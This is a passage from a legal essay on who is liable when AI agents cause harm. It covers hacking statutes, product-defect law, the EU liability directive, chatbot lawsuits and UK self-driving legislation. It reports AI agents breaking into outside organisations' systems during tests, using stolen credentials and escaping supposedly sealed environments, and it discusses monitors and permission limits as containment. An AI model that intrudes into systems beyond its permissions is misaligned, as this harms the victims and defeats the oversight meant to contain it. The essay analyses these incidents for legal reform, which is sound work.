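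*Morris* does help plaintiffs by showing that the lack of a human-chosen target cannot be a complete defence, since Morris did not pick every machine that his program entered. If the purchasing agent's user had told it to get the parts by breaking into whichever supplier had them, the user would have intended unauthorised access even without naming a supplier. Tort law treats a person who aims a punch at one man and hits another as having intended to hit the second. Extending that rule to OpenAI, on the theory that it intended hacking and its agents merely hit the wrong victim, is harder because aiming at the first man was already wrong, whereas OpenAI was entitled to attack its own test machines.

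The other route is to attribute the agents' own purpose to the company. The facts strongly support this, because the agents selected a target for what it held and used stolen credentials to get in. A human contractor who did the same would plainly have acted intentionally, and treating the break-in as an accident would put OpenAI in a better legal position than a company that hired people. One objection is that Congress wrote the statute for human actors. American courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and they give its words the same meaning when a private party sues. Attributing intent would also treat OpenAI as a deliberate hacker when the evidence points to poor containment.

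Cohen and colleagues report another set of incidents, in which Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during security tests because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access. If a court attributed to each company what its agents had apparently taken to be true, it could reach the odd result that Anthropic escaped liability because its models had wrong information about where they were, even though the intrusions were just as real for the three organisations.

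### Do earlier warnings amount to knowledge?

California's law refers to knowledge, not intention, which looks easier to prove. Under the any-employee rule, one engineer who saw the agents inside Hugging Face and left them running would probably be enough. Pooling employees' knowledge could help prove knowledge if one employee knew that the agents had reached the internet and another saw traffic going to Hugging Face. Diamantis's approach would attribute the most knowledge to OpenAI, because the agents' written reasoning was presumably on its servers during the intrusion. OpenAI says its people found out only days later.

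LASST relies partly on wilful blindness, which lets a court treat someone as knowing a fact that they deliberately avoided learning. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the defendant must have believed the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness is not enough. An earlier escape by the agents, followed by a decision to resume testing, is good evidence that OpenAI knew of a risk. To prove wilful blindness, LASST would also need something like an instruction not to check where the agents were connecting.

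A plaintiff could instead argue from probability. Suppose that an agent breaks into someone else's computer in one test run in a thousand, and a developer that knows this carries out 10,000 independent runs. It should expect about ten intrusions. The chance of having none is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or roughly 1 in 22,000. The developer is therefore almost certain that its agents will break into something, although it cannot say when or where. The legal question is whether that near-certainty counts as knowledge.

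There is a decent argument that it is, since the developer could hardly be surprised, but that argument probably fails for a first intrusion. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law suggests counting near-certainty as intent only when the harm threatens a particular person or a small group, and Hugging Face was one of a vast number of possible victims. Similarly, the builder of a long tunnel may be nearly as certain that some worker will be injured, but nobody says the builder injures that worker on purpose. The argument would be much stronger if agents kept returning to the same company's systems and the developer kept running them.

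Earlier warnings therefore help a negligence claim, or a charge that requires only recklessness, more than they help a claim under either hacking law. Mishcon de Reya expects the next company to find it harder to plead ignorance. That is true of ignorance of the risk, but less true of ignorance of the particular break-in. The firm also doubts that the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers the OpenAI incident, because the Act's basic offence requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. Section 250's senior-manager rule would help a British prosecutor only if a senior manager had that intention.

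In an executive order of 2 June 2026, the president directed American prosecutors to give priority to cases of hacking with AI agents, but an executive order cannot change the wording of a statute. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons for switching off any safeguard, since a written risk analysis can answer a charge of recklessness. The same analysis can also prove the charge if it shows that the company saw the danger and went ahead without dealing with it.

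### Which wrongs need a mind

A legislature can most easily make liability independent of the actor's state of mind when the wrong consists of causing harm or falling below a standard of care. Whether the purchasing agent intended anything does not change the supplier's $2 million loss or whether the firm gave the agent too much access.

When the law uses knowledge only to decide when somebody ought to have acted, it can often attribute that knowledge to an entity without deciding whether the entity is a moral agent. In *Meridian Global Funds* (1995), the case in which Lord Hoffmann made his remark about companies, two investment managers secretly used money under their company's control to buy a large stake in another firm. New Zealand law required a large shareholder to report its stake as soon as it knew of it. The board knew nothing, but the court attributed the chief investment officer's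 knowledge to the company, because otherwise boards would have an incentive to pay as little attention as possible. The same reasoning could apply if an AI agent bought the shares. The company would have to report the purchase, but this would not imply that it had acted with bad intent.

Fraud is different because dishonesty separates it from a mistake. A company whose sales agent gives customers false figures should compensate them, but the company is not a fraudster if no human there knew the figures were false. Price-fixing in American law similarly requires an agreement, and two pricing programs that each learn to keep prices high may never have made one. Congress could prohibit the result, but that would create a new legal wrong. Even in *New York Central*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the nature of some crimes prevents a corporation from committing them.

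Hacking, as a crime of deliberate intrusion, requires someone who meant to intrude. But a legislature could create a separate offence of failing to prevent unauthorised access by one's AI agent, with a defence for companies that had taken reasonable steps to contain their agents. It could not simply copy the Bribery Act, which depends on a person having committed the underlying crime. The new offence would have to apply whenever an agent gained unauthorised access to a computer, whatever the agent or anyone else had intended. If a company's defence succeeded, the victim would need some other rule to get compensation.

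## Products: the maker answers for a defect

A company that sells a kettle with faulty wiring has to pay anyone the kettle burns, even if its engineers were careful and nobody knew about the fault. Product liability depends on the condition of the thing sold, so the victim doesn't have to prove a guilty mind, the requirement that makes hacking laws so hard to apply to AI agents. The victim does have to prove that the product was defective, which can be just as hard when the product is a trained model.

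### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises three kinds of defect, which the American Law Institute set out in a 1998 restatement devoted to products.

- **Manufacturing defect.** The product differs from its maker's own design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a hairline crack. The maker is liable however careful its inspections were.
- **Design defect.** Every unit came out as planned, but the plan was unsafe.
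- **Warning defect.** The maker left out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In the purchasing example, a warning could have helped the supplier only indirectly, by leading the manufacturing firm to restrict its agent.

Most disputes about AI will probably concern design, for which American courts use two main tests. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test works for an exploding kettle, but not for every product. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver injured her ankles when a wheel assembly collapsed in a collision. The California Supreme Court held that the test did not fit her case, because people don't know from everyday experience how a car should hold up in a complicated crash. An AI purchasing agent falls between these two cases. Few people know how such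 a system chooses its steps, but most would expect it not to break into a supplier's computers.

The other test weighs a design's risk against its utility. The plaintiff usually has to identify a feasible safer design and show that it would have been worth the cost. Suppose that each year one deployment in 5,000 leads to a break-in costing $2 million, an expected loss of $400 per deployment. A restriction on network access that prevents nine in ten break-ins would save $360 per deployment. A design without the restriction is probably defective if the restriction costs each customer $100 a year in delays and approvals, but probably not if it costs $1,000. California lets plaintiffs use either test, and under the second it requires the manufacturer to prove that the design was worth the risk.

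Weighing a design's risks against its utility is close to a negligence test, since a maker that properly assessed the foreseeable risks would usually pass. Liability for design defects is therefore less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests, and manufacturing defects are the only ones for which a careful maker is certain to be liable.

### What would a safer model look like?

A safer design for a circular saw might include a guard over the blade. The closest equivalent for the purchasing agent is a limit on its permissions, such as letting it contact suppliers only through their public ordering pages. An expert could rerun the task with the limit in place and show that the agent could no longer get in. The developer might reply that the manufacturing firm chose the permissions, which would start an argument over how to split the fault.

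Monitoring is also fairly easy to demonstrate. A second system could read the agent's planned actions and pause anything unusual until a person approves it. The supplier would have to show how many harmful actions the monitor catches and how often it stops harmless ones, because a monitor that interrupts every tenth order could cost more than the break-ins.

More alignment training is the hardest alternative to prove. The supplier can't retrain a frontier model to show that another month of training would have prevented the break-in, and the extra training might have made the agent worse at buying parts. Comparing the model with others is more practical. If a rival's equally capable model broke into far fewer systems in the same tests, that is decent evidence that a safer model was feasible. The developer's records might also show that an earlier version behaved better. A later, safer version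 is less useful in American federal courts, which generally don't let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove a defect but may admit them to show feasibility if the maker disputes it.

Not releasing the model isn't really an alternative design. Courts seldom hold that a whole type of product is too dangerous to sell, though the 1998 restatement leaves that possible for products that are very dangerous and nearly useless, such as exploding cigars. A purchasing agent is far too useful to fall into that category. But the supplier could argue that the developer should have sold a less capable model, if one could have done the same purchasing work.

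### A defect nobody designed

The developer did not design the agent to break in, so the supplier could argue that the break-in shows a manufacturing defect, because the model departed from what its maker intended. The departure would be easy to prove if the developer had published a description of how its models should behave. A court that accepted this argument would make developers pay for nearly every harmful act they had not wanted, and victims would not have to identify a safer design.

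A cracked bottle is defective because it differs from the sound ones, but every copy of the model has the same tendency, and the training process may have run exactly as planned. Courts will more likely treat the tendency as a design flaw than as a manufacturing defect. That seems right, since a description of how a model ought to behave is closer to a list of goals than to an engineering drawing.

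The developer might go further and call the tendency an inherent risk. American courts have long made allowances for useful products that nobody knows how to make completely safe. The standard example is the early rabies vaccine, which could do serious damage but protected people from a fatal disease. If no known training method reliably keeps agents within their limits, the developer can claim similar treatment. But a patient accepts the vaccine's risk in return for its benefit, whereas the supplier neither benefited from the agent nor had a choice about it. Permissions and monitoring can also often contain a tendency that training can't remove.

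### The EU's new rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) deals with unplanned behaviour more directly. It replaces rules from 1985 and defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This is nearly the opposite of Matthias's view that a machine's ability to learn releases its manufacturer from responsibility. But a preamble only guides interpretation. The victim must still prove a defect under the main text, which requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning.

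Software is a product under the Directive, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a free, open-source model online is therefore exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for the model's defects.

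Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software they still control, including updates, or from their failure to supply updates needed for safety. A developer that runs the purchasing agent on its own servers can change the agent at any time, so this defence would be of little use. If continuous learning changes a system substantially, the system counts as newly put on the market at the time of the change.

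The rules on evidence may matter even more in practice:

1. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Lacking a logging function that the law requires counts as breaking the safety rules.
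3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works inside.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. But a developer that responded to a disclosure order the way OpenAI allegedly responded to California's subpoenas would risk a presumption that its product was defective.

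The manufacturer's best remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. After July 2026, a developer could hardly use this defence for an agent that enters other companies' systems, but it might work for an entirely new kind of failure. An outsider's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a developer still owes the victim full compensation if a hacker exploits a security defect in the agent.

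### Why the supplier probably can't use them

The supplier in the purchasing example would probably get nothing under these rules, because it is a company and only human beings, or those who take over their claims, such as insurers, can claim. Even a sole trader would have difficulty, because the Directive excludes property used only for work, data used for work and purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, damage to other property and the loss of private data. If the agent wiped an employee's family photos from a laptop, the employee could claim the cost of recovering them, but the employer could not claim its $2 million.

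The European Parliament and Council deliberately left businesses out because they wanted to protect individuals. One defense of this choice is that businesses can protect themselves by contract, but the supplier never had a contract with the developer.

Hugging Face is a company too, so it would face the same obstacle. OpenAI would also have the defence that it had neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A test outside the EU would not count, and it is unclear whether a test inside the EU would.

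### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products that go on the market from that day. The original wording was "after 9 December", which still appears in the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, but a correction moved the start one day earlier. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

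Many EU states are late in writing the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven that had taken first steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament then passed its law in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

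A victim in a country that misses the deadline generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company. But national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for the delay. National laws will also differ somewhat. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, and that Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumption for complex cases.

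A second EU proposal would have done more for the supplier. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered businesses as well as individuals, and any kind of loss that national law recognises. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's breach of a duty of care caused the AI's harmful output. The proposal still required fault, so it would not have helped the supplier if everyone had been careful. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, which leaves the supplier to rely on national negligence law, without the presumption that would have linked a developer's carelessness to the break-in.

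The agent incidents of 2026 revived the subject. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the centrist parties allied with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about bringing the rules back. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". This example better supports the Directive the EU already has, which makes a charger's maker pay without proof of fault.

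### Chatbots in American courts

The United States has no federal statute that makes software a product for liability purposes, so whether it counts as one depends largely on individual judges. One old obstacle to product liability claims over software is that courts don't treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that strict product liability did not cover the book's contents.

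The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after exchanging messages with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) explains that the federal judge, Anne Conway, treated the Character.AI app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, and was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

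The ruling is weak authority. Conway assumed Garcia's allegations were true and decided only whether the claims could go ahead. She refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

Conway's distinction is easier to apply to agents than to chatbots. A chatbot harms people mostly through what they read, so it can be hard to separate a fault in the app from the ideas it expresses. An agent that breaks into a supplier's system does harm without anyone reading or believing anything. American product liability protects companies and bystanders as well as consumers. The supplier's greater difficulty would be that the law generally doesn't cover financial loss that involves no injury or property damage.

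*Joshi v. OpenAI* may produce the next important ruling. Vandana Joshi sued in Florida in May 2026 over the death of her husband, Tiru Chabba, in a shooting at Florida State University. According to Rinkerman, she alleges that the student charged with the shooting had talked to ChatGPT for months in a way that would have alarmed any thinking human. In her view, OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to refuse such conversations and to alert a person. Three days before she sued, OpenAI announced a feature that can notify someone the user has chosen if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. This suggests that alerts are feasible, but it doesn't show that they would have singled out a future gunman without also flagging many harmless users.

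Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, said in April 2026 that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", but his product claims don't depend on ChatGPT being a person. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, uses every version of the design test. It alleges that ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, that its dangers outweighed its benefits and that OpenAI could have adopted safer designs. A separate claim alleges a failure to warn.

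The consumer-expectations argument is the most promising, because few people expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. Florida's Supreme Court also held in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that a plaintiff need not prove a safer alternative design. That helps the state, because the alternatives in its complaint are vague. One is to build ChatGPT "without the harm-causing features", which gives engineers little idea what to change. Others, such as listening to the company's own scientists and keeping its safety research teams, concern how the company is run rather than how the product is designed.

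The state claims that the dangers of having a chatbot outweigh any benefit, which amounts to arguing that OpenAI should not have released one. That will be hard to prove for a product with millions of users in Florida. Product liability also normally compensates particular people for their injuries, while the state claims damages on behalf of the general public.

Congress could settle whether AI is a product. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. The bill has not become law. Since then, senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

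### Vladeck's case for liability without a defect

Suppose the supplier's experts study the purchasing agent for a year and find no affordable design that would have prevented the break-in. The supplier would then probably lose a design claim. David Vladeck considered a similar problem with driverless cars, for which some statutes now name who answers for a crash, in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). He argued that when a driverless car causes a crash that nobody can explain, its makers should be liable without proof of a defect. He gave four reasons:

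- People injured through no fault of their own should receive compensation.
- The makers can absorb the loss or spread it across their customers through prices, which the victim can't do.
- Both sides avoid the expense of arguing over a cause that nobody can find.
- Companies may innovate more under a predictable rule than under an unpredictable search for fault.

The most persuasive reason to apply this rule to AI agents is that it saves legal costs, since experts can spend a lot of money studying a model's behaviour and still not explain it. Predictability is a less convincing reason. A carmaker can estimate future crashes from the miles its cars have driven, but a developer may have no comparable record for failures that affect every copy of a model at once.

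Vladeck's rule would also need something other than a defect to trigger payment. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, the harm is clearly one the law should compensate. But a purchasing agent can properly cost a supplier $2 million by finding a cheaper rival, and the developer should not have to pay for that. A legislature would have to list the events that trigger payment, such as unauthorised access to a computer or the destruction of someone else's data. The supplier could then recover a $2 million loss by proving that the agent had broken into its computers, without having to explain why.

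## Self-driving vehicles: a statute names who answers

Britain has adopted something close to Vladeck's rule for self-driving cars. One statute lets a cyclist injured by a self-driving car claim from its insurer without proving a defect or explaining what the software did. A second provides for a company to answer to the government for how the car drives. Much of the scheme is not yet in force, but it is the most developed attempt to decide in advance who is responsible for an autonomous system.

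### The insurer pays first

Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself in a public place. The victim doesn't have to show that anybody was careless. If the vehicle belongs to a public body that is exempt from insuring it, that body is liable instead. The Act covers death, injury and damage to property other than the vehicle, and insurers generally can't use policy terms to avoid paying.

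The insurer can then recover its money from anyone liable under ordinary law, such as a manufacturer that sold a defective car, according to HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018). Companies that can afford experts still argue over defects, but the cyclist doesn't have to wait for them to finish. If nobody was at fault, the cyclist would have no claim in negligence, but the insurer still pays. It bears the loss itself and presumably raises its premiums.

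The victim's own carelessness can still reduce the payment, and the victim must still prove causation. If a self-driving car hits a child despite driving perfectly, a court would have to decide whether the car "caused" the accident.

### A company answers for the driving

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a vehicle that passes a self-driving test. To pass, the vehicle must be designed to travel autonomously and be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Because this definition depends on what people are doing, applying it doesn't require deciding whether the car understands anything.

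An authorisation applies to particular features in particular places and conditions. The government could authorise a car to drive itself on motorways in dry weather, for instance, but not in towns. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. The company must be competent, reputable and financially sound. If nobody on board is ready to take over during a journey, a licensed operator must also detect problems and deal with them.

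These companies answer mainly to the government, which can fine them or suspend an authorisation, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). Victims still claim from the insurer, but CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the government can also order a company that broke the rules to put things right for road users, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

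Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the system drives, and does not commit an offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The immunity covers only the way the car is driven, so a user-in-charge can still commit an offence by being drunk. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a user who tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't. It generally ends if the car asks the user to take over and the user fails to do so in the time allowed.

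### What is in force in December 2026

The insurer's liability has been law since 21 April 2021, but it covers only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves, and the list was still empty when Parliament passed the 2024 Act.

Only parts of the 2024 Act are in force. Its rules on tampering with self-driving equipment took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses began on 15 May. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "driverless" to market vehicles that the government hasn't listed or authorised.

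The government cannot yet authorise any vehicle, because Parliament must first approve a statement of safety principles. The transport minister Simon Lightwood promised in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) to put the statement before Parliament in 2027. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. Until then, there will be no authorised self-driving entities, and nobody in a driving seat will have the immunity.

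Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, but under the older rules for minicabs. A licensed driver sits behind the wheel and remains legally responsible even while the software drives (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). At that point no operator had completed even the first stage of the new permit process in London, so the British scheme, though promising in design, has almost no track record.

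### American states choose a driver

American states started with the narrower problem that traffic laws impose duties on a driver, and a driverless car doesn't have one. Florida treats the driving system itself as the operator while it is engaged. Texas treats the system's owner as the operator, but only for judging compliance with traffic and vehicle laws. In California, if nobody is in the driver's seat, the operator is whoever caused the technology to engage.

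In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to cite. California's legislature had passed AB 1777 the year before, and from July 2026 it lets officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is not itself a fine, but the department controls the company's operating permit, which is worth far more than a traffic fine would cost.

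Florida's wording only defines "operator" for the state's traffic laws and doesn't make software a legal person. The software still can't own money, hire a lawyer or pay a fine. Similarly, the federal road safety regulator told Google in 2016 that it would treat the company's driving system as the "driver" under some vehicle standards, which gave the system no rights or debts. The British Act refers to a vehicle that "has committed a traffic infraction", but the company behind the vehicle may be punished, not the vehicle itself.

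A statute that only deems software the driver can still do harm, because it relieves the human driver of liability without replacing them with anyone who has assets. The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have proposed holding a "computer driver" to a human driver's duty of care and making the manufacturer liable when the software breaches that duty. This resembles Huberman's approach to vicarious liability but avoids the argument over who the employer is. It seems better than Florida's rule alone, which leaves a victim to work out who is liable for the operator.

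### Benavides v. Tesla

If the car only assists a human driver, these rules mostly don't apply, and a jury may have to divide the fault. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, according to Claims Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was seriously injured.

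In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026.

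The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had left out three features: a geofence to stop drivers using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other trade groups reply that such features were not standard in 2019. They say no car of the time could have prevented the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and overriding the car's safety systems. They also warn that carmakers will drop helpful technology if offering some of it obliges them to offer more.

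The point about the accelerator is serious because it makes it less certain that extra braking technology would have helped. The point about industry standards is weaker. General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with both a geofence and a driver-facing camera since 2017, so Tesla could have known that both were feasible. A geofence might also have helped earlier, by discouraging McGee from relying on Autopilot there.

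Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the case was still pending in the latest U.S. Chamber of Commerce listing. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, who is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's design, has also weighed in. Electrek reports that his arguments overlap with those behind a failed state bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems. The appeals court could reduce the punitive damages without changing Tesla's 33% share of the fault.

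More than seven years after the crash, the litigation continues. If the jury's finding stands, it will also matter to developers who rely on human supervision as their main safeguard. McGee was legally the driver and admitted taking his eyes off the road, but the jury still held Tesla partly responsible because its system made that easy to do.

### Could the scheme cover AI agents?

The roles in the British scheme fit the purchasing agent fairly well.

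| Role for a self-driving vehicle | What it answers for | Closest match for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Compensating the victim | None, unless someone chose to buy cover |
| Authorised self-driving entity | Keeping the vehicle safe and legal | The developer |
| Licensed operator | Dealing with problems on journeys with nobody in charge | The manufacturing firm, or a company that runs the agent for it |
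| User-in-charge | Taking over when asked | The employee |

The supplier would benefit most from the first two roles. On the day it discovered the break-in, it would know whom to claim from, and the government would know which company had to fix the agent. But copying the 2018 Act word for word would not let the supplier recover its $2 million, because the Act doesn't cover purely financial loss. A legislature would also have to replace "accident" with a list of triggering events, as it would for Vladeck's rule.

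Authorisation is harder to copy, because a regulator has no measure like crashes per million miles for an agent that does tasks as different as ordering parts and rewriting a firm's accounting software. The 2024 Act's approach of authorising features rather than whole vehicles would help. A regulator could authorise an agent to place orders through suppliers' public ordering pages without certifying everything else the underlying model can do.

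The agent's domain would then be those pages, but software leaves its domain more easily than a car. A car that strays from its approved motorway is still on a road, where people expect cars. A purchasing agent with an internet connection can reach computers whose owners have never heard of it, and leaving the domain may itself be the harm. The named company must therefore remain liable outside the domain. Otherwise it would have the same excuse as an employer whose worker was on a frolic. The 2018 Act avoids this problem because the insurer's liability depends on whether the vehicle was driving itself, not on whether it was allowed to be there.

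British drivers already had to buy insurance, so Parliament could add the risks of self-driving to an existing system. No comparable duty covers AI agents in general. It would be easier to require firms to record data. A car's authorisation must make it possible to tell which self-driving feature was engaged at any moment, and the firm behind an AI agent could similarly be required to record which agent was acting, what permissions it had, and whether a human had approved the step. Britain also plans to have independent inspectors look for the causes of self-driving incidents without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do. Similar inspectors would have been useful after the Hugging Face intrusion, when much of what outsiders learned came from OpenAI's own reports.

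Authorisation before deployment would not have prevented that intrusion, because OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them. But one rule in the 2024 Act could apply to tests. Once in force, it will make it an offence to use a vehicle on a public road with nobody able to control it, unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. If the vehicle kills someone, the maximum sentence will be life imprisonment. The prosecution won't have to prove that anyone intended harm, but defendants can escape conviction by proving that they did not know the facts and could not reasonably have known them.

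A legislature could write a milder version of such a statute for agents that can break into computers and that reach the public internet without authorisation or oversight. OpenAI could then argue that it believed its test environment was sealed. The court would have to decide whether that belief was reasonable after the earlier escapes that LASST alleges, which is much easier than deciding whether OpenAI "knowingly" entered Hugging Face.

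### More autonomy, more responsibility for the developer?

In the British scheme, responsibility for the driving moves from the person to the company when the system takes over. In 2025, Lisa Soder and colleagues drew on the 2024 Act to propose that responsibility for what an AI agent does should shift from the user to the developer as the agent's autonomy rises. A user would answer for much of what the agent does if they approved every order before it went out, but for very little if they typed one sentence and left the agent to work unsupervised.

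This is a sensible starting point, because responsibility should fall on whoever is in a practical position to prevent the harm. But a car's self-driving feature is either on or off, whereas an agent can be partly supervised. An employee might approve its payments and never see its network connections. The manufacturing firm also decides how much autonomy the agent gets, so a rule that shifted all responsibility to the developer would reward the firm for switching off the approvals.

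Developers could also exploit the rule. A company might state in its terms that users must review every action, then sell an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour. On paper, the user would be supervising the agent closely and would therefore be responsible. Benavides suggests that American juries may not accept this, but it would be better not to leave the matter to juries.

The 2024 Act has a useful test for whether supervision is real. When a car asks its user to take over, the user must be able to notice the request and have enough time to respond, and the car must cope safely if the user does nothing. The law could hold an agent's requests for approval to the same standard. If the employee has gone home and nobody answers, the agent should stop. If it breaks into the supplier's system instead, the developer should not be able to blame the employee for failing to supervise it.

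## Making the AI system itself the defendant

Under the British scheme, a victim claims from an insurer and the government holds a named company to account. A legislature could also let the supplier sue the purchasing agent directly. No court would allow that today, because the agent is not a legal person. Legal personhood requires at least the ability to sue and be sued, according to an essay from the Future of Life Institute. A short statute could make the agent a legal person, but the supplier would still have to identify it after the break-in. The agent would also need money, someone to answer the claim on its behalf and a remedy that a court could enforce.

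### What a suit against software requires

Identity is the hardest of these to provide. The agent that broke in was one running copy of a model, and it may have stopped running when the task ended. The model itself, meaning the file of numbers that the developer trained, would also make a poor defendant, because thousands of other customers use the same file and the developer may replace it before the trial. A registered deployment would make a better defendant. A public register would give the firm's purchasing agent a number linked to the agent's permissions, records and money. The registration could survive a change of model, just as a company survives the replacement of its entire staff.

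The register would need a rule about copies, because otherwise the firm could leave the old registration with a $2 million debt and start a new copy the same afternoon. When a company splits up, EU law makes its successors liable, within limits, for debts that one of them fails to pay. A legislature could treat copies of an agent the same way.

An agent has no money unless somebody gives it some. The firm could pay into a fund, buy insurance in the agent's name or let the agent keep a share of what it saves on parts. Somebody must also receive the claim, instruct lawyers and decide whether to settle. The law already provides for defendants who can't do this themselves, such as young children. Alexander and colleagues describe how courts have treated religious idols as persons by appointing human caretakers who can sue on their behalf. The developer would be an obvious but untrustworthy caretaker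 for the purchasing agent. If the developer feared that the supplier would sue it next, it might have the agent admit everything and hand over the whole fund to end the matter.

Paying damages out of a fund is a simple remedy. An order to stop entering other companies' systems is harder to enforce, because only people with control over the model or its permissions can carry it out, so the court would end up ordering the developer or the firm to act. A court could also order somebody to shut the agent down, which would prevent another break-in whether or not the agent understood why.

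None of these requirements involves moral agency. A cargo ship meets them all because it has a registration and a market value, its owner can appear in court, and the court can seize and sell it. In one American case, *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the defendant was a shipment of wine. Naming a thing as defendant lets a court decide who gets it when the owner is absent or unknown. Alexander and colleagues explain that such cases don't hold the thing responsible for anything. Naming an AI agent as defendant could help in the same way if nobody could trace its operator, since a court could seize the agent's account or server without making the agent a legal person.

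### The slave's fund and the company

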